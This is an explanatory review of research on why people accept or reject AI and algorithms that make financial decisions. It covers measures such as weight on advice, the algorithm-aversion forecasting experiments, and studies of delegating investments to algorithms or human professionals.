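# Why people accept or reject AI systems that make financial decisions

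## What it means for AI to make a financial decision, and how acceptance is measured

AI systems now take part in many household decisions about money. Some recommend an investment or a cheaper insurance policy. Others manage portfolios, score loan applications, or trade and pay from a customer's account. Financial firms have long used simpler software for some of this work, and doubts about leaving judgment to formulas are older still. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the scholarly discussion to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the predictions of statistical formulas with those of human experts.

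Financial advice from an AI system can help or harm people only if they act on it, so it matters a great deal whether they accept these systems. But acceptance can mean very different things, from reading a chatbot's opinion on pension funds to letting software move your salary. Researchers also measure acceptance in several ways, which can give different results for the same person.

### Who decides and who acts

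In the simplest situation, AI advises and the person acts. For example, a budgeting app warns a customer that their balance will not cover Friday's electricity bill and suggests moving £80 from savings, and the customer decides whether to move it.

AI can also act after the customer approves. For example, an app finds a savings account with a better rate and fills in the forms, but the switch goes through only when the customer taps a button.

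Some customers go further and let AI act alone within limits they have set. A customer might tell the software to keep £500 in the current account and move anything above that into savings. The software then makes the transfers without asking and notifies the customer afterwards. This is delegation, which means letting someone or something else make and carry out a decision without approving each step. A robo-advisor works in much the same way once the client has signed up. It is a regulated service that builds and rebalances a client's portfolio using fixed rules or models, with little or no human contact. Customers can also delegate to an AI agent, a system that takes actions itself rather than only recommending them. Customers of the American broker Robinhood, for example, can use AI agents for trading.

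In a loan application, by contrast, AI makes a decision about the person. The applicant enters their income and debts, the lender's model turns them into a score, and a refusal may arrive within seconds. The lender chose the system, and the applicant cannot set its limits and may not know it exists.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in consumer finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a finer scale with five roles for the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator asks AI to summarise the terms of a product, while an observer monitors the results as AI acts within agreed boundaries. Mills argues that the concerns change along the scale, from accuracy and reliance at one end to consent, accountability and redress at the other. The scale describes people who work with a system, so it has no obvious place for loan applicants,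 whom a system judges. The roles are also less distinct in practice, since a customer who taps "approve" on every proposal without reading it has more or less delegated the decision.

### What the label "AI" covers

At least three technologies are called AI. Rule-based portfolio software follows instructions written by people. For example, if a portfolio has a target of 60% shares and they climb above 65%, the software sells enough to get back to 60%. A statistical credit model is a formula that analysts fit to the records of past borrowers to estimate an applicant's chance of default. The lender chooses the cut-off. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and writes an answer to whatever the user types. Mills notes that many of the older, task-specific systems behaved predictably once in use, whereas the newer general-purpose models may answer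 similar questions differently and can produce plausible but false statements.

The research covers an equally mixed set of systems. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, use "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. In several experiments by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm was an average of other people's estimates. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, showed pension savers portfolios from two versions of OpenAI's GPT.

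A finding about one of these systems may not hold for another. Users can check how far off a forecasting formula was once the outcome is known, but a chatbot's mistake can appear in a fluent paragraph, where a user without expertise is unlikely to spot it. People who would stop using the formula after a large error might keep following the chatbot because they don't notice its mistakes.

### Four measures of acceptance

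Stated willingness is the easiest measure to collect, because a researcher only has to describe a service and ask whether people would use it. For Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), the consultancy Yonder showed each respondent three versions of one of five services, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts. In the first version the AI only made recommendations, in the second it acted with permission each time, and in the third it acted alone on preset instructions. After each version, respondents rated how likely they would be to use it if it were available now.

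Answering "probably" in such a survey does not commit a respondent to anything. Respondents have to imagine the product, its price and the ways it could fail, and they may imagine these differently. The descriptions referred only to "an AI", so one person may have pictured a chatbot and another a standing order with extra features. Everyone also saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, so answers about the last version may partly reflect a contrast with the less autonomous ones before it.

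In an incentivised choice, participants pick a human or an algorithm to make a decision and earn more if their pick does well. Dietvorst and colleagues, for instance, let people tie their bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, gave people an investment choice both as an imagined scenario and with £1 of real money, because reactions to a hypothetical may differ from behaviour when something is at stake.

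A pound at stake in an experiment is still far less than a pension. An either-or choice also excludes people who would like to hear from both the human and the algorithm before deciding. Logg and colleagues point out that when the human option is the participant's own judgment, choosing it over the algorithm could reflect either distrust of algorithms or overconfidence. To distinguish between the two, researchers need to compare the algorithm with another human adviser.

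Weight on advice, which the researchers Harvey and Fischer introduced in 1997, captures the middle ground. The participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. The measure is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person then moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

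Suppose a saver holds 20% of her money in shares. Software advises 60%, and she raises her holding to 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points towards the advice, so the weight she gave it is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it in full.

Logg and colleagues tested whether the source matters by giving everyone the same number but telling some people it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Any difference in the weight participants gave the number then reflects their assumptions about the source. Without that comparison, we can learn little about attitudes to algorithms from the saver giving one a weight of 0.25, because the saver might have given a human adviser the same weight.

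If the saver's first answer is already 60%, the same as the advice, the formula divides by zero. If she starts at 59% and ends at 62%, the weight is 3, although she has barely moved. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns about this instability, and about values below 0 and above 1. A common fix, called trimming, is to count negative values as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Logg and colleagues do this, as do Niszczota and Abbas in *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), who applied the formula to a question about monthly saving. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, discusses another fix, which ignores direction and divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the gap remaining to the advice. For a saver who starts at 20% and receives advice of 60%, the versions compare as follows.

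| Final share | Weight on advice | Trimmed weight | Ratio ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 |

Trimming makes a saver who moved away from the advice look as if she ignored it, while the ratio that doesn't account for direction makes her look as if she followed it a little.

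A mean weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group adopted it and half ignored it. Acceptance is even harder to measure for a whole portfolio, because people can change it in ways unrelated to the recommendation. Choi and colleagues, whose participants spread a balance over eleven products, therefore looked separately at whether people revised at all, whether they moved toward the advice, and how far they moved. No version of the measure shows whether a person would have sought the advice in the first place.

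Measures of actual sign-up and use, such as accounts opened, money deposited, advice followed and customers leaving, come closest to what firms and regulators care about, but they reveal little about people's reasons. People may join a service because it is cheap or because their bank promoted it, and may stay because closing an account takes effort. Those who sign up are also self-selected, so their experience is a poor guide to how everyone else would react. Surveys can ask about current use, as Yonder/FCA did separately from willingness, but the figures then depend on people's memory and on whether they recognise AI when they use it. For loan applicants, sign-up is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because they applied for the loan and not for the model. Their objections are more likely to surface as complaints, appeals or applications to another lender.

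### What might move people one way or the other

Eight candidate drivers come up repeatedly in studies and in disputes about real products.

- Expected performance is the return, saving or accuracy that a person thinks the system will deliver, compared with the alternative.
- A visible error is a mistake or loss that the user sees and attributes to the adviser or system, and it may damage trust in software more than trust in a human.
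- Control is the power to approve, change, limit or stop what the system does.
- Human presence ranges from hybrid advice, in which software builds the portfolio and a human adviser is available to the client, to human sign-off, in which a person has the final say before the output reaches the customer or takes effect.
- Fairness is a matter of whether the system treats similar people alike, and of whether they believe that it does.
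- Recourse is a formal way to complain, get a review of a decision or obtain compensation.
- Cost includes fees and minimum balances as well as the time it takes to set up and supervise the system.
- Familiarity is experience with such systems, and it lies close to what Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, call conventionality, roughly whether using an algorithm for the task is normal practice.

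Real services tend to combine several drivers of acceptance. A bank that puts an adviser on the phone adds human presence, but it also gives customers someone who can hear complaints and stop a trade. If more people then sign up, researchers cannot tell from the sign-up figures alone which change caused the increase. Experiments can vary one driver at a time, but with smaller stakes and in a more artificial setting.

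### When turning AI down is a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgment, or one's own, to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Tariq and colleagues instead use "aversion" to mean judging an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a human. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) observe that the term sometimes covers any preference for humans, even when humans are better or nobody knows which is better. They consider the preference an apparent mistake only when the algorithm performs better.

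Low acceptance is not in itself an error. Calling it one requires evidence of how the AI system compares, after fees, with the person's real alternative, which might be a good human adviser or an untouched savings account. What the person could have known also matters, because someone who declines a new service with no track record may be acting sensibly even if the service later does well.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* offers a rough yardstick for numerical advice. If people weight their first answer and the advice in proportion to how precise each seems to them, the weight on advice is *r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the precision of the advice divided by that of the first answer. A weight of 0.25 implies an *r* of one third, so the saver who went from 20% to 30% behaved as if the advice were a third as precise as her own judgment. If the two were equally precise, she should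 have gone to 40%. If the advice pooled four independent estimates, each as good as hers, *r* would be 4, and she should have given the advice a weight of 0.8 and gone to 52%. To judge whether 0.25 is too low, the researcher has to establish the actual ratio separately.

This measure suits forecasts better than portfolios. How much of her savings a person should hold in shares depends on how she would cope with a loss, so there is no single correct figure to estimate. She may also have information the software lacks, such as that her job is insecure. People also value things other than returns. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a retiree who picks his own investments, though he realises a robo-adviser would probably earn him more, because he wants the choice to be his. Someone could disagree with that trade-off without thinking he had miscalculated. When AI acts on its own, the assessment should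 cover the size of the worst possible loss and who would bear it, as well as average performance.

People also make the opposite mistake, overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong and their own judgment or another source would have been better. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A person in a hurry may follow a chatbot they do not much trust, which is one more reason not to infer behaviour from a survey about trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe two failures: misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, where they reject its capabilities. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with a system's reliability and safety, would avoid both.

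A customer who sees only a recommendation has little basis for judging whether the model does better than a human would, and a loan applicant who sees only a refusal has even less. An applicant who wants a human to review the file shows algorithm aversion only if the human would do no better than the model. The lender usually has the records that could show which does better.

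## Experiments in which people watch an algorithm make mistakes

For decades, researchers had mostly anecdotes to explain why people reject formulas that outperform experts. Some thought people wanted perfect forecasts, while others thought people saw algorithms as dehumanising or unable to learn. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues tested a simpler idea, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make mistakes. They gave the example of drivers, who usually forgive themselves for choosing a slow detour but may stop trusting a GPS that chooses the same one.

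### The 2015 forecasting studies

In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer for a master's degree in business (MBA). They read about real past applicants, including their test scores and interview quality, and predicted each one's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model fitted to the records of hundreds of earlier students also predicted these ranks, using the same information.

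The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they had been after each one. The second saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results. The third made forecasts and saw both their own errors and the model's. The fourth skipped the practice round.

Everyone then made 10 forecasts. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay, which was $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all 10 forecasts.

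Four more studies varied this design. In one, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, so their own abilities were not at stake. In another, all 206 participants saw both sets of errors, and the researchers tested different pay rules. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. The larger study repeated the smaller one because the researchers had seen weaker results in similar studies and wanted to check that the result was not due to chance.

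The model did better than the humans every time. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 from their own.

People were less likely to choose the model after seeing its forecasts. In a blog review of the paper, Daniel Kluver estimates that around 60–70% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Seeing a human's errors had no significant effect on the choice. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

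Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after seeing their own errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lower confidence in the model does not fully explain people's choices. In the larger airline study, people who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed that the model would miss by 6.5 ranks on average and that they themselves would miss by 8.3. They overestimated the model's error, which was actually about 4.4 ranks, but still expected it to do better than they would. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

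The effect also varied considerably in size. It was larger in the first MBA study than in the airline studies, where the model's lead was much greater. In the larger airline study, among people who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. In the smaller airline study, the effect was no longer statistically clear when the researchers counted only the people who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts. The model's larger lead may plausibly have softened the reaction, but we can't be sure because the tasks and participants also differed.

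### Letting people adjust the forecast

People in these studies had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, and few real services offer such a stark choice. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. Participants predicted how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

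In a laboratory study with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A second study, run online with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust each forecast.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it |
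|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

People who think they can spot the model's mistakes have a good reason to prefer a version they can correct. But that can't explain much of the jump from 47% to 68%, because a 2-percentile change barely helps when the typical error is 17.5 percentiles. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, even if it was very small.

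The third study, with 818 people, tested whether this lasted once people had used the model and learned how large their errors were. In the first round of ten forecasts, some had to use the model unchanged, while others could adjust it. They then chose a method for a second round. More than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Thirty percent of those who had been able to adjust it in the first round chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had had to use it that way. The researchers note that people in the latter group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how poor those forecasts would be. That may explain part of the gap.

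Adjustments can also make a good forecast worse. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who could adjust the model without limit missed by 20.3. Those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 for people who left it alone. A tight limit therefore seems to give people the control they want with little loss of accuracy, at least when they have no information that the model lacks. If an investor knows she will need her savings next spring and the model doesn't take this into account, a tight limit could stop her from making a sensible change.

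People also like being able to adjust human forecasts. In another experiment, the option to move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The researchers had told participants that the algorithm and the person were equally accurate, with an average miss of 17.5 percentiles, yet more than twice as many people chose the algorithm when they couldn't adjust the forecasts. These participants had only read about the errors, not watched them happen.

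### Why other experiments find a preference for algorithms

Logg and colleagues found a similar preference in 2019 when they gave people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The result was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how much one stranger would like another (38% against 26%). The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the last of these experiments. On average, the academics expected people to prefer the human advice.

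These results differ from those of the 2015 studies mainly because participants in these experiments gave their final answers before learning how accurate the advice was. People in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform did not avoid it either. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err.

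The studies also differ in what people compared the algorithm with. In most of the 2015 studies, the alternative was the participant's own judgment, which people tend to overrate. To test how much this matters, Logg and her co-authors reused the airline task without a practice round. They found that 88% of participants tied their bonus to the model when the alternative was another participant's forecast, compared with 66% when it was their own. Attachment to one's own judgment can therefore explain some apparent algorithm aversion, but not all of it, because watching the model err also put people off in the 2015 study where the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

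The results also depend on how researchers measure acceptance, because the same opinion of an algorithm can count as appreciation in one experiment and rejection in another. Suppose someone trusts her own forecast slightly more than the algorithm's. In an advice experiment, she might move her forecast 45% of the way towards the algorithm's, and researchers would count this as appreciation if people moved only 30% of the way towards a human's. If she had to choose one of the two forecasts, she would keep her own, and researchers would record a rejection.

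Forecasting experience reduced the preference for algorithmic advice. Logg and her co-authors gave similar tasks to 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the lay participants did. The professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the same advice from an algorithm. Experienced investors might respond similarly, but the experiment did not include any.

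### When losing trust after an error makes sense

A mistake is evidence about how reliable an adviser is, whether the adviser is a person or an algorithm, so it is reasonable to trust the adviser somewhat less after seeing one. How much less depends on how often even a good adviser can be expected to make mistakes.

Suppose a client is 80% sure that an adviser is good, and knows that a bad adviser is wrong half the time. Let *e* be the share of calls that a good adviser gets wrong. After one error, Bayes' rule gives the client's new level of belief:

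$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.8 \times e}{0.8 \times e + 0.2 \times 0.5}$$

Suppose a client is 80% sure that an adviser is good, then sees the adviser make an error. If good advisers are wrong 20% of the time and bad ones 50%, the client's belief falls to 0.16/0.26, or about 62%. If the adviser is an algorithm, and the client expects good algorithms to be wrong only 5% of the time and bad ones 50%, the same error reduces belief to 0.04/0.14, or about 29%. The client reasons the same way in both cases and has no bias against algorithms beyond expecting more of them.

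| Share of calls a good adviser gets wrong | Belief after one error | Belief after two errors | Correct calls in a row needed to get back to 80% after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 4% | 4 |
| 20% | 62% | 39% | 2 |
| 45% | 78% | 76% | 2 |

The dispute is therefore partly about whether such high expectations are reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 61% of the states exactly right, but it got only 12% exactly right. The researchers had described it as a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts, which may have raised expectations. People who expected such accuracy were wrong, but it was sensible for them to lose confidence sharply after the practice round.

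In investing, expecting a 5% error rate would be badly wrong. Many good strategies lose almost as often as they win and make their money from a small edge over time. One loss should therefore matter little. At the 45% error rate in the last row of the table, the client would need to see 14 losses in a row before thinking the adviser was more likely bad than good.

A losing trade differs from a malfunction, though. If software buys the wrong fund or makes the same payment twice, it is reasonable for customers to expect such errors to be very rare and to trust the software much less after one. But they may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a losing trade, because both show up as money missing from an account.

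High expectations can explain why people reasonably lose confidence in a model that makes mistakes, but not why they would choose a worse forecaster. People who watched the model and a human make the same 15 forecasts could compare them directly, so their earlier expectations of the model should no longer have mattered much. Many still bet on the human, although most had seen the model forecast more accurately.

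That choice could be defended on some grounds. Fifteen forecasts are a small sample, and the gap in the MBA task was modest: the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the humans by about 27. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That would be a good reason to choose a beginner who will make forecasts for many years, but the paid round in the MBA task gave no feedback to learn from.

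Some people may also have wanted a chance at an exceptional result. Later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people will accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, especially when outcomes are uncertain. Human forecasters vary more than algorithms, so their forecasts are more likely to be very good or very bad. An investor might choose a human fund manager for this reason, but would expect to earn less if the human does worse on average.

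### Trust after losses in financial experiments

In the forecasting studies, a large miss was usually a sign of a poor forecast, but market outcomes are much noisier. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) describes an artificial stock market in which 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, could trade three stocks three times a day for three weeks. About half traded alone in the first week and with an algorithm in the second, and the rest did the reverse. In the third week they chose whether to keep the algorithm. At the end, the researchers paid each person the value of their portfolio from one randomly chosen week.

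Each stock switched at random between a good state, in which its price usually rose, and a bad state, in which it usually fell. The best strategy was to hold stocks that were probably in the good state and sell the others. This strategy was right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing and 45.2% for selling winners and keeping losers. Selling winners and keeping losers is a well-known habit of investors called the disposition effect.

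Some participants had an active algorithm that followed the best strategy, and others had a passive one that blocked trading. About half could override their algorithm. In the first week, participants with any version of the algorithm traded better on average than those without one, who showed the disposition effect. Yet only 36.7% of participants chose to keep the algorithm for the third week.

Whether participants kept the algorithm varied with recent results, both their own and the algorithm's. Gaudeul and Giannetti divided participants into quarters by how often their own decisions had turned out right. In the least successful quarter, who were right 43% of the time, 46% kept the algorithm, compared with 31% in the most successful quarter, who were right 59% of the time. In the quarter where the algorithm had done worst, 25% of people kept it, compared with 41% in the quarter where it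 had done best.

Those results were mostly luck. A week of trading alone involved 63 decisions, and over that many, chance typically moves the share of correct decisions up or down by about 6 percentage points. The best strategy's advantage over doing nothing was less than 5 points. One week could not reliably show participants whether the algorithm was any good, but many seem to have treated it as reliable evidence.

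Unlike those in the 2015 studies, the participants were not especially lenient towards themselves. Among people who had used the algorithm first, a 10-point rise in the share of their own decisions that turned out right went with a drop of about 10 points in adoption, while the same rise in the algorithm's success went with an increase of about 7 points. People who had used the algorithm second showed a similar pattern, although the effect of their own success could not be distinguished from chance. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a human more readily for the same losses.

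Here too, people were more likely to keep the algorithm if they could override it, at least among those who had just used it. Of these people, 41% kept the active version when they could not override it, and 50% did when they could. For the passive version, the shares were 19% and 32%. In the first week, people who could override the active algorithm did so for 22% of its decisions, which moved their trading away from the best strategy. Unlike the forecasters who could shift a number by only 2 percentiles, these traders could reverse a decision completely.

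Wealth Professional's *Should investors shed their pro-robo bias?* describes an experiment by Nizan Geslevich Packin, a law professor at Baruch College in New York. Packin asked 800 Americans to imagine various investment situations, telling some that their advice came from a human expert and others that it came from an online algorithm. The algorithm group was more confident in the advice. Packin then told everyone that the investments had performed disappointingly. The algorithm group remained more confident and more willing to use the same source again.

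This result and the 2015 result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If confidence in the algorithm starts higher, it can fall further than confidence in the human and still be higher afterward. Researchers need to compare the size of the two drops to find out whether people punish algorithms more. Packin's participants also read about one disappointing result with no money at stake, while the forecasters watched 10 or 15 predictions and then had to bet on the next ones. The steady confidence of Packin's participants may have been reasonable, since a single bad return is weak evidence of the quality of investment advice.

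Packin found the preference worrying. She thinks many people see algorithms as a superior authority that calculates the right answer without emotion, which makes them less likely to seek a second opinion. Her proposed remedies include requiring providers to disclose that their algorithms may be biased. In the worked example, such a warning might also lead customers to expect less accuracy and so react less strongly when the algorithm loses money.

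### Where the wider dispute stands

Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and used two conditions to explain the mixed results on whether people prefer AI or humans. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to the individual. If either condition is not met, they tend to prefer the human.

This fits the experiments above fairly well. Guessing a weight or ranking states by airline traffic requires calculation, not a personal answer. Watching the model fail weakens people's belief that it is more capable than a human, so they can come to prefer human judgment. Financial decisions vary more in how much they depend on the individual. A forecast of next year's interest rates is the same for everyone, but a retirement plan depends on the client's health, family and tolerance for losses. The same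 person could therefore trust an algorithm with the forecast and want a human for the plan.

In another meta-analysis, Zehnle and colleagues (2025) found that resistance to AI has been falling, so the 2015 studies may overstate how reluctant people would be today. But people who are more willing to try AI will not necessarily be more forgiving when it errs. Regular use could teach them that even good systems make mistakes, which would soften their reaction to each one. If it instead leads them to expect near-perfect results, a single loss could damage their trust more than it did in 2015.

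## Experiments in which people choose a human or an algorithm to invest their money

Investing differs from forecasting exam ranks or airline traffic in ways that could change whether people trust a human or an algorithm more. A sound investment can still lose money, an adviser may profit at the client's expense, and some investors care about what the companies they own do. Experiments on investing have found conflicting preferences, partly because they include different combinations of these features.

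### Five experiments on fund managers

*Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five online experiments with 3,828 participants in total. In the first three, people imagined that their pension or mutual fund let either a human manager or a computer algorithm decide which companies to leave out of its portfolio. In the third, they also considered letting the manager or algorithm invest more heavily in some companies. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for the manager or algorithm to make these decisions, that the manager or algorithm should be the one to make them, and that this should be forbidden. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged the three into a score for how acceptable participants found the arrangement.

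In the last two experiments, participants chose between real human forecasters and a real algorithm.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Human | Algorithm | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | Leaving out morally controversial industries | 2.95 | 2.64 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1,231 | Leaving out controversial or ordinary industries | 3.45 | 2.83 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 683 | Leaving out controversial industries or investing more in them | 3.48 | 2.58 | −0.81 |
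| 4 | 705 | Who would predict stock prices better, with a bonus at stake | 48% | 52% | +0.08 |
| 5 | 743 | Whom to choose when both were equally accurate overall | 57% | 43% | −0.30 |

The last column shows Cohen's *d*, which lets researchers compare results measured on different scales. For the ratings, it is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.90 points and the standard deviation was about 1.1, which gives a *d* of about −0.81. A negative value means people favoured the human.

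The average effect across all five experiments was −0.39, a moderate preference for the human manager equal to a little over 0.4 points on the rating scale. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had judged the human manager would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. If people were choosing between the two, an effect of this size would mean that about 60% pick the human and 40% the algorithm.

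The average also combines very different results. Niszczota and Kaszás calculated −0.39 by assuming that all five experiments measured the same underlying effect. A method that allows the effect to differ between experiments gave a similar average, −0.36, but with much more uncertainty (95% confidence interval −0.64 to −0.08).

### Skill at returns and the right to exclude companies

In the fourth experiment, participants saw a year of past prices for several stocks. They chose between a neural network trained on those prices and the 11 best performers from an earlier test of 101 people. Participants doubled their pay if they chose the more accurate forecaster. Under these conditions, the general preference for humans disappeared.

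The type of stock still mattered. Among participants who saw ordinary stocks, 56.5% chose the algorithm, compared with 47.8% of those who saw stocks from controversial industries. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 47.8% is too close to half to show that people preferred humans for the controversial stocks.

The preference for humans returned in the fifth experiment, after the researchers told participants that the humans and the algorithm had been about equally accurate overall. This time it was almost the same for controversial stocks (57.0%) and ordinary ones (57.6%). When Niszczota and Kaszás combined the two experiments, they found no clear difference in this preference between the two types of stock.

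People may think an algorithm is good at predicting prices without thinking it should decide what their pension fund owns. A saver who would use its forecasts might still object if it sold her shares in an arms manufacturer for moral reasons. Later share prices would not show whether the sale was morally right. She may also want the decision to come from someone who shares her moral values, can explain the reasons and can take responsibility. In the first experiment, half the participants learned that excluding controversial companies might slightly reduce their returns. This made no clear difference to their ratings, which suggests they were thinking about more than profit.

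The second experiment is harder to explain this way. The gap between the human and the algorithm was larger for ordinary industries (0.77 points) than for controversial ones (0.51 points). Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that an algorithm can easily follow a rule to drop every tobacco company, whereas finding the badly behaved firms in the car industry takes judgment. But the participants who considered ordinary industries had not read that the exclusions would be for moral reasons, so they may instead have disliked giving a machine so much freedom with their pension.

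Participants in the fifth experiment could explain their choices in writing. Those who chose the algorithm used the word "bias" eleven times as often as those who chose humans, and "emotions" three times as often. Those who chose humans wrote more about industries, knowledge and experience. The preference for humans was stronger among people who owned no stocks (*d* = −0.45) than among those who did (*d* = −0.15).

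### Clients who delegated more often to an algorithm

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, found the opposite preference in a Swedish experiment with 550 members of the public and 408 finance professionals. The members of the public, who played the part of clients, first made 25 investment decisions of their own. In each, they spread 100 kronor (about $11) across two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. They then had the chance to replace all their decisions with someone else's. The researchers randomly assigned each client to one of three offers:

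- an investment algorithm, which 37.9% accepted
- a professional who would earn exactly what the client earned, which 25.9% accepted
- a professional who would receive a flat 200 kronor whatever happened, which 16.9% accepted.

Chance alone would not easily explain either gap. No client chose directly between an algorithm and a professional, so the ranking comes from comparing three groups. Most people in every group chose to make their own decisions. Those who delegated were willing to pay about the same for each option, between 31 and 35 kronor on average.

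Clients who delegated chose a level of risk from 1 to 4, and the algorithm followed it exactly. Suppose each krona in asset A returns 2.40 kronor if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while each in asset B returns nothing on heads and 0.80 kronor on tails. For a client who wanted no risk, the algorithm would put 25 kronor in A and 75 in B, which returns 60 kronor either way. For a client who wanted the highest expected return, it would put all 100 kronor in A, which returns either 240 kronor or nothing.

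The professionals interpreted the same instructions less consistently than the algorithm. A quarter of the portfolios they built for clients who wanted risk level 2 were riskier than half of those they built for level 3. Clients did not see this inconsistency before choosing, but they read that the algorithm would maximise their expected profit at the risk level they set. The experiment may overstate how attractive a real investment algorithm would be, because that promise is believable in a game with known odds but nobody can make it about the stock market.

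Clients whose trust in algorithms was one standard deviation above average were about 17 percentage points more likely to delegate to one. The equivalent figures for trust in professionals were 12 points with shared earnings and 7 with flat pay, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. The researchers asked about trust after clients had made their choice, so some may have reported more trust because they had just delegated.

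Holzmeister and his co-authors also tested whether people delegate so that they can blame someone else for a bad result. Clients who admitted to blaming others were more likely to delegate overall. The estimated effect was almost as large for the algorithm as for the professional on flat pay, but it was statistically clear only for the professional. People may therefore find it about as useful to have an algorithm to blame as a person, but the results are too uncertain to confirm this.

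### How fear of betrayal differs from fear of loss

The researchers deliberately left out advisers who could gain at the client's expense. The professional on flat pay had little financial reason to try hard, but no reason to harm the client. A chapter of Kormylo's 2023 dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill*, covers advisers with such a conflict of interest. The chapter became the journal article *Till Tech Do Us Part*.

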